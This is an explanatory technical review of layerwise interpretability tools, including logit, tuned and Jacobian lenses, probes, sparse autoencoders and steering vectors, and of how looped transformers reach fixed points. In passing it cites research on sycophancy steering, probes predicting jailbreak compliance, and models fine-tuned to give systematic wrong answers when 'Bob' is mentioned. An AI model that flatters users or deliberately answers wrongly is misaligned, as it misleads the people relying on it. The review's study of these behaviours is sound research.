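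The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its perplexity was lower in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested. Its perplexity also tended to fall with each layer in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, so the decoded predictions moved smoothly towards the final prediction.

They then tested whether a translator trained on one layer works on another. The transfer penalty is the increase in the translator's loss when it reads states from a different layer. In Pythia 12B, penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers. They were also lower between layers with more similar covariance matrices, with a Spearman correlation of −0.78. (Spearman correlations compare rankings, and −1 would mean that a more similar pair of layers always had a lower penalty.) Transfer was worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the other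 direction.

The penalty depends on depth as well as mismatch, because states in later layers are easier to decode. Suppose layer 10's translator has a loss of 4.0 on its own layer and 3.9 on layer 14. The penalty is −0.1, which looks like perfect transfer. But if layer 14's own translator has a loss of 3.5, the loss is 0.4 higher with layer 10's translator. Comparing each transferred translator with the one trained for the target layer would separate the two effects.

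Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with that component's average over the dataset. They then removed each direction from the model's state, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the final output. The effects on the lens and on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's output but little effect on the model's.

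A second test compared how the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities shifted, as well as by how much. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the state's values along the ten directions most important to the lens with values from another text. The shifts agreed more in later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

The decoded predictions are also related to an example's difficulty. In Pythia 12B, when the model settled on an answer to a question earlier in training, the decoded answer also tended to settle at an earlier layer. With the tuned lens, this correlation was positive on all eleven tasks compared, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and it was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them.

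### Would the predictions improve anyway?

The main objection to treating these results as evidence of refinement is that decoded predictions would tend to improve with depth in any trained network. An image classifier, for example, might detect edges in its early layers, then wheels and windows, and finally cars. A readout trained on the wheel detectors will recognise cars better than one trained on the edge detectors. Accuracy would rise smoothly with depth even if no layer before the last contained an estimate of what the picture shows.

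This objection applies most strongly to the tuned lens, because each layer gets its own translator. The logit lens uses the same readout at every layer, so its convergence in GPT-2 is better evidence that the later layers share a space with the output and move towards it. But it doesn't show that later layers respond to the current prediction. Before normalisation, the lens's scores are running totals of what each layer has contributed. A running total can become more accurate with each contribution even if no layer uses it, just as a vote count can become more accurate with each vote even if no voter sees the count.

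The causal tests address a different objection, that the lens has learned to use features the model ignores. In the car example, erasing the wheel detectors would hurt both the readout and the classifier, so the detectors would pass the tests even though no layer was updating a prediction.

Transfer between layers is more relevant. A readout trained on a layer that represents wheels would fail on one that represents edges, so low transfer penalties suggest that the layers of Pythia 12B encode much of the same information in similar ways. But neighbouring states in a residual network share most of their content whenever the updates are small, so a translator should still work one or two layers away in any case. A stricter test would train one translator on all layers at once and check whether its loss still fell with depth. If it did, the improvement couldn't come from a better readout at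 each layer.

A translator can also do computation that the model hasn't done yet. In the rotation example, the state (0, 2) may have already meant A at that depth, with the remaining layers only changing its encoding, or it may have favoured B, with the remaining layers changing the answer. The inputs and outputs are the same in both cases, so the translator learns the same mapping.

The same ambiguity appears in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data. On simple regression tasks, the logit lens matched the output only in the later layers, with layer 7 critical to the change, but a linear probe could already recover the answer from layer 5. One task was to compute z = a + b·c. If layer 5 stored a and b·c along separate directions, the probe could recover z by adding them, even if the model had not yet computed z as a single quantity.

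Later layers can bring a prediction closer to the model's final output while making it less accurate. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which the examples in the prompt had incorrect labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the decoded predictions peaked in an earlier layer and fell to chance by the last one.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a lens that estimates how a state affects the output, instead of learning to predict the output from it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It replaces the remaining layers with a matrix J_l:

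JacobianLens(h_l) = softmax(LN(J_l h_l) W_U)

Each entry of J_l describes how much one coordinate of the final state changes when one coordinate of h_l changes slightly. The researchers compute these derivatives by backpropagation and average them over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. They also average over the effects on the current and later positions, so the lens shows which words a state tends to make the model produce now or later. If J_l is the identity, this lens is the same as the logit lens.

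In the rotation example, J_l is the rotation itself, so the Jacobian lens also gives A a probability of 87%. If the remaining layers instead add (3, 0) to every state, J_l is the identity, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The lens then still gives B 87%, although the model outputs A.

The Jacobian lens also treats correlated features differently from the tuned lens. Suppose two features always have the same value in the training texts, but later layers use only the first. A tuned lens could predict the output equally well from either feature or from a mixture. The Jacobian lens gives the second feature no weight, because changing it has no effect on the output.

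Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars before giving its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of depth onwards. The logit lens gave only fragments below 58% of depth, then showed "Mars" followed by "red". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens skips ahead to the output.

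They then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction at each layer | None | Learned matrix and constant | Average derivative of the final state |
| Match with the model's next-token output | Intermediate at most depths | Best at every depth | Worst at most depths |
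| Recovery of intermediate concepts | Second overall | Last overall | Best on all six sets |

These results don't show that one lens is the most accurate in general. The prompts were designed to have unspoken intermediate concepts, which the tuned lens isn't trained to reveal. On two of the six sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens would score badly for predicting that token correctly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the tuned lens is designed mainly to show what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing.

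The intervention results are more informative about what the model uses. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either other lens. Swapping one concept for another with the Jacobian lens also changed the answer to match the new concept more often than with the other lenses. The Jacobian lens had an advantage in these tests because its directions come from measured effects on the output. But those effects are averages over unrelated texts, so the lens could still have failed on these questions.

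The comparison also showed that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of its difference from the logit lens came from the learned constant. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same predictions. The tuned lens's advantage at these layers therefore came from a correction that was the same for every text. This is further reason to doubt Gupta and colleagues' interpretation of the common words they decoded from early layers as the model's first guesses. They studied different models, though, so confirming this would require repeating their analysis without the constant.

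### Independent comparisons of the lenses

The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens was smaller in an outside test. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses on Minerva-7B, an open language model, to look for answers that the model represented but suppressed. The Jacobian lens found them on more prompts at every range of depth, but the largest difference was 25 prompts to 21. For a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the Jacobian lens showed the names of competing painters 16% of the way through the model, where the logit lens showed nothing related. From 64% onwards, the two lenses were almost indistinguishable.

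The gap can be much wider for a single state. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the Jacobian lens gave an unspoken sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer, while the logit lens returned only fragments of punctuation. The example was selected to illustrate one model's behaviour, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The choice of lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can help explain closed ones, replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no significant effect on its results. The check used only one training run and a few layers. The finding is plausible because the study compared only a positive and a negative label, and a bias towards unrelated words matters less in that comparison than in ranking the whole vocabulary.

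Even a lens's top-ranked token can be a poor guide to a state's effect on the model's output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". At layer 20, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower". Moving this state into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

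### Predictions and other contents of the state

A result from the Jacobian lens also challenges the idea that every layer refines a guess about the next token. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" at a range of layers, and showed the rest of the word only in the last few. The middle layers were representing something that wasn't needed to predict the next token.

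Such contents can affect the answer. When the researchers removed the directions most active under the Jacobian lens, Sonnet 4.5 did worse on multi-step questions than an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Sonnet's scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. So some middle-layer contents seem to be intermediate results that later layers use, and a lens trained to predict the final output can easily miss them.

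The same layers could still be refining a next-token prediction. A state has thousands of dimensions, so it can contain a rough prediction along some directions and intermediate results along others. The contents identifiable with the Jacobian lens accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the states. A smooth sequence of decoded predictions can therefore describe one part of the state accurately while most of the layers' work happens in other parts of it.

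In the first third of the network, the lens's readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the average derivative is a poor approximation across so many remaining layers. The lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" separately but not "prompt injection" as a single concept. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that researchers have extended it to concepts that span several tokens.

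## What layerwise tools assume about the layers

Most of the common interpretability tools need the layers to share a space, at least near the layer where researchers apply them, and some need progress toward the output. None of them needs the transformer to be recurrent over depth, which would mean that different steps apply the same function.

For tools that only read states, this follows from what they take as input. Suppose two networks produce identical states at every depth on all the texts a researcher has collected, but one reuses a single layer and the other has different layers. A lens, probe or autoencoder receives only a state, so it gives the same results for both networks. In the one-number model from the first section, for example, three copies of the second layer would produce the same states as the three different layers.

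Steering vectors and activation patching also depend on the layers after the intervention, but only on their combined effect. If a researcher changes the state at layer 15, the later layers turn it into an output whether or not they resemble one another. A method that needed every layer to compute the same function might estimate one update rule from all the layers together and use it to predict what each one does. *ReSAE* comes closest to this, because it predicts later states from earlier ones with a linear map and an offset, but it fits a separate map for each pair of layers.

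| Tool | Shared space | Small updates | Progress toward the output | Same function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, one readout for every layer | Yes, with the final layer | No, but they help | Only to read the results as a developing prediction | No |
| Tuned lens, fitted at each layer | Only after a linear correction | No | Only to read the results as a developing prediction | No |
| Linear probe at one layer | No | No | No | No |
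| Sparse autoencoder at one layer | No | No | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder trained across layers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Crosscoder | Only after a linear correction | No | No | No |
| Steering vector | Only to use it at another layer | No | No | No |
| Activation patching | Only to move states between layers | No | No | No |

A probe at layer 15 assumes only that the chosen property can be read from the states at that layer. Activation patching assumes even less when the replacement state comes from the same layer as the state it replaces, because the remaining layers then receive a state that the model produced at that depth.

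So the success of a tool fitted separately at each layer is weak evidence for refinement. A tool that researchers fit at one layer and reuse at others could fail if the layers encoded information differently, so its success is stronger evidence, though mainly that the layers share a representation space. For the same reason, the tuned lens's low transfer penalties in Pythia 12B were more informative than the steady improvement of its predictions.

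### When each layer has its own probe

Probes trained separately at two layers can be equally accurate while detecting different properties. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at each layer to separate true from false statements, using simple factual statements without the word "not". The accuracy measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one has 0.

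From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on. But on negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they consistently labelled true statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the probes classified both kinds correctly.

One explanation is that the early probes detect whether the words in a statement belong together. "Paris" and "France" go together whether the sentence says Paris is in France or says it is not. Anyone who looked only at accuracy on the original task would conclude that the network represents truth from layer 4 onwards. Applying the layer 6 probe to the states at layer 16 would have been a better test of whether the two layers represent the same thing.

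### One dictionary for every layer

A sparse autoencoder trained on all layers at once has to describe them with the same set of directions. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders mainly on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They treated the state at each layer as a separate training example, so the autoencoder never received the layer number. It could use only 32 features to describe each state, chosen from a dictionary with 64 features per dimension of the state, or 32,768 features for the smallest model, whose states have 512 dimensions.

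The autoencoders left about 8–11% of the variance in the Pythia states unexplained, which Lawson and colleagues describe as comparable to the share left by autoencoders trained on one layer. The fit was worse in newer models, with 21% unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

A good fit alone wouldn't show that the layers share a space, because a dictionary this large could reserve different features for different layers. Lawson and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over depth. If a_l is the activation of a feature at layer l for one token, that layer's share of the activity is

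a_l / (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_L)

These shares form a distribution over layer numbers, and its variance measures the spread. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 2 for one token and only at layer 4 for another, with equal strength. The variance is 1 over both tokens together but 0 for either token alone. If the feature were equally active at both layers for both tokens, the variance would be 1 for each token alone and for both together.

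Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which the average feature was active was 54–88% of the variance for all features combined. If every layer of a 24-layer model contributed equally, 54% would correspond to a standard deviation of about five layers. Most features therefore weren't confined to one layer, which is good evidence that directions remain partly useful across layers. But for a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the feature's own total, so a typical feature was active in a narrow range of layers that differed between tokens.

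Lawson and colleagues had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. The refinement view predicts something similar, since a layer that improves an estimate of a feature should leave the feature active. The features' brief activity counts against this prediction, but the autoencoder may contribute to it. The autoencoder allows only 32 active features per state, and Lawson and colleagues rescaled the states to a standard size. Suppose a feature contributes a component of length 3 to a state of length 10, and later additions make the state three times as long. The component is still there, but its relative size has fallen from 30% to 10%, so it may no longer be among the 32 strongest.

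They also passed the states through a tuned lens first, to correct for representation drift. Features were then active over more layers for a single token, but over fewer layers across the whole dataset, where the share fell to 37–41%. The linear correction therefore didn't simply make the layers look more alike.

A crosscoder relaxes the requirement for common directions. *ReSAE* credits the method to Lindsey and colleagues (2024). A crosscoder computes one set of feature activations, f, from several layers together, then reconstructs each layer with its own matrix of directions:

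f = ReLU(E_1 h_1 + E_2 h_2 + … + E_L h_L + b)

reconstruction of h_l = D_l f + c_l

Here E_l and D_l are learned matrices, b and c_l are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Suppose a layer rotates every state a quarter turn clockwise, so that a feature points along (1, 0) before the layer and (0, −1) after it. A crosscoder can describe this as one feature with two directions, while the autoencoder of Lawson and colleagues would need two features. A crosscoder feature that spans ten layers therefore shows that those layers contain some of the same information, but they may encode it differently. Testing whether the layers share a space would require comparing the feature's directions in D_1, D_2 and so on.

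Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design and dropped it. With a single set of activations for all layers, they couldn't plot how a feature's activity changes with depth. They also doubted that one set of features suits both early layers, which mainly represent the current token, and later ones, which represent more of its context.

### Matching features from separate dictionaries

Researchers can also train a dictionary for each layer and then match similar features across layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) did this for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using public autoencoders with about 16,000 features each. Given two layers, the method pairs their features one-to-one to minimise the total squared difference between the weights of paired features. It first rescales the weights using each feature's activation threshold, because state vectors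 get longer with depth and the thresholds grow with them.

A language model then compared written descriptions of the paired features and labelled each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, but more did after layer 10. When the comparison started from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually and remained considerable for about five layers.

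Some of the early failure came from the autoencoders. The first six averaged 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 active features per token, so autoencoders for adjacent layers sometimes divided the states very differently. When Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with more similar averages, the matched features predicted the next state better. A mismatch between two autoencoders' features can therefore reflect how researchers trained the autoencoders as well as how the model's representations change.

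One-to-one matching also gives every feature a partner, even if no good partner exists. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, across separate training runs with the same objective, matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights can pick the same partner for many features, although far fewer pairs are strongly aligned. Studies of persistence across depth should therefore report how similar the partners are, and compare that with the similarity of partners from two autoencoders trained on the same layer. If only 40% of features have a close partner in a second dictionary for the same layer, finding close partners for 35% in the next layer would indicate very little change.

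Without that comparison, low matching rates between layers are hard to interpret. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied transformers trained on gene activity in single cells and found that only 2–3% of features had a match in the adjacent layer. The representations may change rapidly between layers, or separately trained dictionaries may divide similar states in different ways.

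The same study gives a reason not to treat persistence as a sign of importance. About 60% of the first-layer features that lasted at most three layers corresponded to known biological categories, but only 3.7% of the few that lasted four to ten layers did.

The most persistent features in language models have clear but often simple meanings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically generated descriptions of matched features in different layers. The average similarity was 0.682 for the pairs whose directions matched most strongly and 0.157 for weakly matched pairs. The strongly matched pairs were overwhelmingly features for single tokens, especially names such as "Cruz" and "Matt". The embedding already contains the current token's identity before the first layer runs, so these features could persist without any layer processing them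 further.

### Persistence without refinement

A residual connection copies the state forward, so information persists unless a later layer changes it. Suppose layer 5 writes a feature into the residual stream as a component of size 3 along some direction, and no later layer adds anything along that direction. The component then stays at size 3 through to the output. A probe fitted after layer 5 would read it correctly at layer 25, and matched autoencoder features might appear to follow it through the network, even though no layer has refined it.

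A feature can persist even if later layers don't avoid its direction. If states have 1,000 dimensions and twenty later layers each add a random vector of length 1, each addition typically changes the component along that direction by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The typical total change is √20 × 0.03, or about 0.14, so the feature still has a value close to 3. Real additions aren't random, but the example shows how little unrelated updates can change one direction when there are so many dimensions.

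A basic control is to compare the tool with copying the previous layer's state. Balagansky and colleagues used their matched features to replace a layer of Gemma 2. They encoded the state before the layer, replaced each feature's direction with that of its match in the next dictionary, and decoded the result as the layer's output. After layer 10 this did little harm to the model, which they take as evidence that matched features have similar meanings. However, encoding and decoding the previous state without any matching predicted the next state at least as well, and did better in early layers. In a separate comparison at layers 20 and 21, matching also raised the loss more than copying did. The matches may still identify similar features, but they didn't explain any of the change from one layer to the next.

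*ReSAE* removes the predictable part before training the autoencoder. For two selected layers, x and y, it fits an affine map (a matrix A and an offset c) from the earlier states to the later ones and trains the later autoencoder on what is left:

r = h_y − (A h_x + c)

If a feature that appeared to persist is missing from r, the later layers added nothing to it that the map couldn't predict. The method also gives an idea of how much ordinary dictionaries repeat. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing the states at several layers with reconstructions in a single run raised the loss by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary autoencoders but only by 0.74–1.09 with ReSAEs, depending on the spacing of the layers. In Pythia 1.4B, however, ordinary autoencoders were usually better for removing a misleading attribute without damaging useful information.

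As a control for refinement, though, this subtraction can remove too much. Suppose that a layer closes half of the distance between a one-number state and a fixed target of 10. Then the new state is

h + (10 − h) / 2 = 5 + h / 2

This is an affine function of the old state, so the map predicts it exactly and r is zero. The layer has refined the estimate, but subtracting the map's prediction removes that refinement along with the copied content. Subtracting only h_x would keep the refinement.

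Another approach is to examine what each layer adds to the residual stream. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on one layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream captured different features. If a feature is present in the stream from layer 6 to layer 12 but absent from any attention or MLP output after layer 6, the model is only carrying it forward.

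The most direct test of refinement is to change the feature's value. Suppose a researcher raises it by 1 after layer 6 and leaves the rest of the state alone. If later layers only carry the feature, it will still be 1 higher than normal after layer 8. If layers 7 and 8 each correct half of the remaining error, the difference will fall to 0.5 and then 0.25. The feature's normal value also has to persist in the unmodified network, because layers that erase the feature would shrink the difference too.

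### Probes and steering vectors at other layers

Few experiments train a probe at one layer and test it at others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) did so in five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, a study of why models sometimes comply with requests they should refuse. The probes used the state at the last token of a prompt to predict whether the model would comply. From 10,800 prompts, the researchers drew datasets in which the model complied with half of the prompts, then trained the probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

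Probes trained on one layer worked well at nearby layers, and their accuracy fell smoothly with distance. This fits a gradual drift in representations better than a sudden change of coordinates, although a sudden change in only some directions might not show up in the accuracy figures. Neural networks with eight hidden units transferred better than linear probes.

The probes also worked better when transferred to later layers than to earlier ones. Copying forward would produce this asymmetry, because the residual stream can carry the information read by a layer 10 probe to layer 20, while a layer 20 probe may rely on information that the model hasn't yet computed at layer 10. Probes tested on their own layer were also slightly more accurate at deeper layers, so a fair comparison would measure each transferred probe against the one trained on the target layer.

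For steering, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested a vector outside the layer it came from. They gave Llama 2 Chat pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters. One answer showed a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other showed its opposite. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between the two states at the answer letter:

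v_l = average of (h_l with the behaviour − h_l without it)

For each of seven behaviours, researchers added a steering vector to the model's state and measured the effect on 50 new questions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, vectors added at the layer they came from worked best at layer 13 and the layers next to it. Vectors from nearby layers pointed in similar directions, and this similarity declined more slowly with the distance between layers in the second half of the network.

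Panickssery and colleagues then added the layer 13 vector at other layers. It still changed the model's answers, and at some earlier layers the effect was larger than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They conclude that the vector is a general representation of the behaviour and not specific to its layer. They suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by layer 17.

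The success at earlier layers is weaker evidence than it appears. A vector added at layer 9 stays in the residual stream, so it also reaches layer 13, where it came from. The state there is

h_13 + v_13 + (changes in what layers 9 to 12 add)

The behaviour could therefore change even if the vector had no effect on layers 9 to 12. To test for such an effect, a researcher could subtract the same vector just before layer 13. Any remaining change in behaviour would have to come from the vector's effect on those layers.

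The drop after layer 17 also has more than one possible explanation. Even vectors extracted from later layers had less effect there, so the decline may reflect where the model can be steered at all. A fair comparison at layer 20 is between the layer 13 vector and layer 20's own vector. A fixed vector also becomes smaller relative to the residual stream as the stream grows.

More recent results suggest that vectors from the first few layers differ from those of later layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors from several sets of questions, each extracted at the layer selected for that set. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors from two benchmarks and a pooled dataset had cosine similarities of 0.72–0.91, but the vector from a third benchmark, taken at layer 3, aligned with none of them. All the unaligned vectors in the paper's comparisons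 came from layers 1 to 7. They also came from different questions or prompts, so the layer may not be the cause. Extracting vectors for every dataset at both an early and a middle layer would separate the two effects.

Newer studies often steer several layers at once, which doesn't necessarily test whether the layers share a space. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compared steering single layers, ranges of neighbouring layers and all layers together. It transferred vectors between text and images, but always applied them at the layers they came from. Steering four neighbouring layers adds four vectors to the same stream. If they point in nearly the same direction, later layers receive a combined vector almost four times as long. A stronger effect may then come from the larger combined vector rather than from steering more layers.

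### The same tools in Mamba and RWKV

If the tools depend on how the residual stream works, they should still work when something else replaces attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested this on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models. These models carry information between tokens in an internal memory of fixed size. Each layer still has its own weights and adds its output to a residual stream, so if m_l is the layer's memory of earlier tokens, the update is

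h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l, m_l)

Paulo and colleagues trained the tuned lens on three Mamba models and one RWKV model, and it worked much as it does in transformers. Its perplexity was lower than the logit lens's at every layer and fell steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, the tuned lens mostly decoded the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix for embedding and decoding tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, and nostalgebraist found that the logit lens almost never ranked the input token first in GPT-2.

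For steering, they compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size, after pretraining both on the same dataset and fine-tuning them on the same conversations. At the most effective layer, adding a steering vector to the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. This does not show that one vector works throughout the network. Adding a vector to Mamba's internal memory also worked. Using both methods together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because steering the residual stream already changes the memory.

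The probes came from an experiment on whether the correct answer can be read from a model's activations when its output is wrong. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both models on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob".

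| Probe | AUROC in Mamba | AUROC in BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference between average states | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The probes worked slightly better in Mamba on average, though on two of the eleven tasks they were no better than guessing in either model. The experiment tests transfer between kinds of questions, not between layers, so it provides little evidence about a shared space.

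Together these results show that lenses, probes and steering vectors don't depend on attention. They fit the view of Paulo and colleagues that the tuned lens needs only residual layers that normalise their input before processing it. They don't show that it needs those layers, because every model in the study had them. A useful comparison would be the original transformer design, which normalises the whole sum after each addition:

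h_(l+1) = norm(h_l + F_l(h_l))

In this kind of model, every layer rescales everything that earlier layers wrote, so the final state is not a simple sum of the layers' contributions. Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether iterative inference describes such a model. A probe fitted at one layer could still work, since it doesn't depend on how the state arose.

The study also doesn't show how the tools would perform in a looped transformer, because the recurrence in Mamba and RWKV runs over tokens, not depth. Each token passes through layer 10 only once, so a probe for layer 10 always reads states from the same depth.

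## How looped language models use their repeated layers

In a looped transformer, by contrast, a tool fitted to one layer may have to read several different states. How much those states differ depends on how the model uses its loops. Tied weights guarantee only that every loop applies the same function. Recent experiments show that the other three properties depend on the model's design.

### The four most studied designs

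Blayney and colleagues ran the same experiments on four looped models, which differ in most of their main design choices.

| | Ouro 1.4B | Huginn-0125 | Retrofitted Llama | Parcae 770M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in prelude, block and coda | 0, 24, 0 | 2, 4, 2 | 4, 6, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Input injection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loops in training | 4 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Virtual layers at that number | 96 | 132 | 200 | 60 |
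| Normalises the residual stream | After every loop | After every attention and MLP step | No | No |
| Origin | Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch | Converted from Llama 3.2 1B | Trained from scratch |

Ouro's block is the whole network, so each loop is as long as a complete small language model. The other three models repeat a short block between a prelude and a coda. This lets them process the input once and produce the output once, while Ouro uses the same 24 layers for both. Ouro's training also sums the losses measured after each loop, which encourages each loop to end in a state that decodes to a good prediction.

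The loop counts for Huginn and Parcae are averages. Huginn's developers drew a new number of loops at each training step and, according to *Inside the Loop*, backpropagated through only the last eight. A model trained this way can't rely on a particular loop being the last.

All four models normalise the input to attention and to the MLP, and retrofitted Llama and Parcae use this standard layer design unchanged. Huginn also rescales the residual stream after each addition. If n stands for normalisation, its layers compute

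u = n(h + Attn(n(h))), then h' = n(u + MLP(n(u)))

Ouro normalises what attention and the MLP add to the state, then normalises the whole state at the end of each loop. Blayney and colleagues list a normalisation at the end of Huginn's loops too. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, counted calls to normalisation modules while Huginn ran and found none at the end of a loop, though their method could have missed one. The disagreement matters little because the last step of Huginn's block already normalises the state.

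### How each layer reaches its own fixed point

Suppose that a block has reached a fixed point, so another loop leaves the state X unchanged. If G_1, G_2, …, G_k are the layers of the block, then

G_k(… G_2(G_1(X)) …) = X

Let Y = G_1(X) be the state after the first layer. Applying G_1 to both sides gives

G_1(G_k(… G_2(Y) …)) = Y

A full pass through the loop that starts after the first layer therefore returns to Y. The same argument works for every other layer, so each layer has its own fixed point, and the state cycles through these points.

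A looped model's state can converge across loops while its individual layers still make large updates. For example, suppose the state is one number, the first layer halves it and the second adds 3. Starting from 0, the state after each loop is 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. The state after the first layer approaches 3, so eventually the two layers make updates of about −3 and +3, which cancel over the loop.

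Blayney and colleagues looked for fixed points in trained models by running each model for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems. At each loop, they measured how far each layer's state was from the same layer's state in the last loop. This distance fell rapidly in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae. It is zero at loop 128 in any model, because the last loop is compared with itself, so the evidence for convergence is how early the distance fell.

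Ouro's states kept drifting, although the change from one loop to the next became small. Steps can shrink without the state ever settling. For example, if every step pointed the same way and step t had length 1/t, the 128th step would be less than 1% as long as the first, but the total distance moved would still grow without limit.

Even in the models that converge, a few tokens either cycle through a set of states indefinitely or keep moving in one direction. In Huginn, this happened to about 0.02% of GSM8K tokens, or 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's persona came before the problem. Blayney and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by inspecting examples, but such tokens remained rare with other settings.

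### Why attention patterns settle

Attention weights depend on a layer's input X through

softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d)

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is the width of an attention head. In an ordinary transformer, the next layer has different matrices, so its attention can change abruptly even if the state hardly does. In a looped model, a layer has the same matrices in every loop, so its attention weights can change only if its input changes.

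Blayney and colleagues prove a limit on that change. If b bounds the size of the layer's input and κ is the size of W_Q W_Kᵀ, both measured with a suitable matrix norm, then

change in attention weights ≤ (bκ / √d) × change in input

For example, if bκ/√d were 20, an input change of 0.001 could change the attention weights by at most 0.02. So as the states converge, the attention weights must converge too.

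Over eight loops, each layer's attention pattern in all four models was most similar to the same layer's pattern in other loops. This was true even in Ouro, whose states don't converge, so similar attention patterns aren't evidence of a fixed point.

### Why input injection helps a model converge

Blayney and colleagues partly explain convergence with an equation that Parcae's developers use. It separates the linear part of a loop from the rest:

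x_(t+1) = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e)

Here x_t is the state after t loops and e is the injected input. A and B are matrices, and R is everything nonlinear that attention and the MLPs add. Without R, repeated loops give

x_t = A^t x_0 + (I + A + A² + … + A^(t−1)) B e

The first term is what remains of the starting state. It shrinks toward zero over repeated loops if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The state then approaches (I − A)⁻¹ B e, which depends on the input but not on the starting state. The earlier example has this form, with A = 0.5 and Be = 3, so its limit is 3 / (1 − 0.5) = 6. With A = 1, the state would grow by 3 in every loop.

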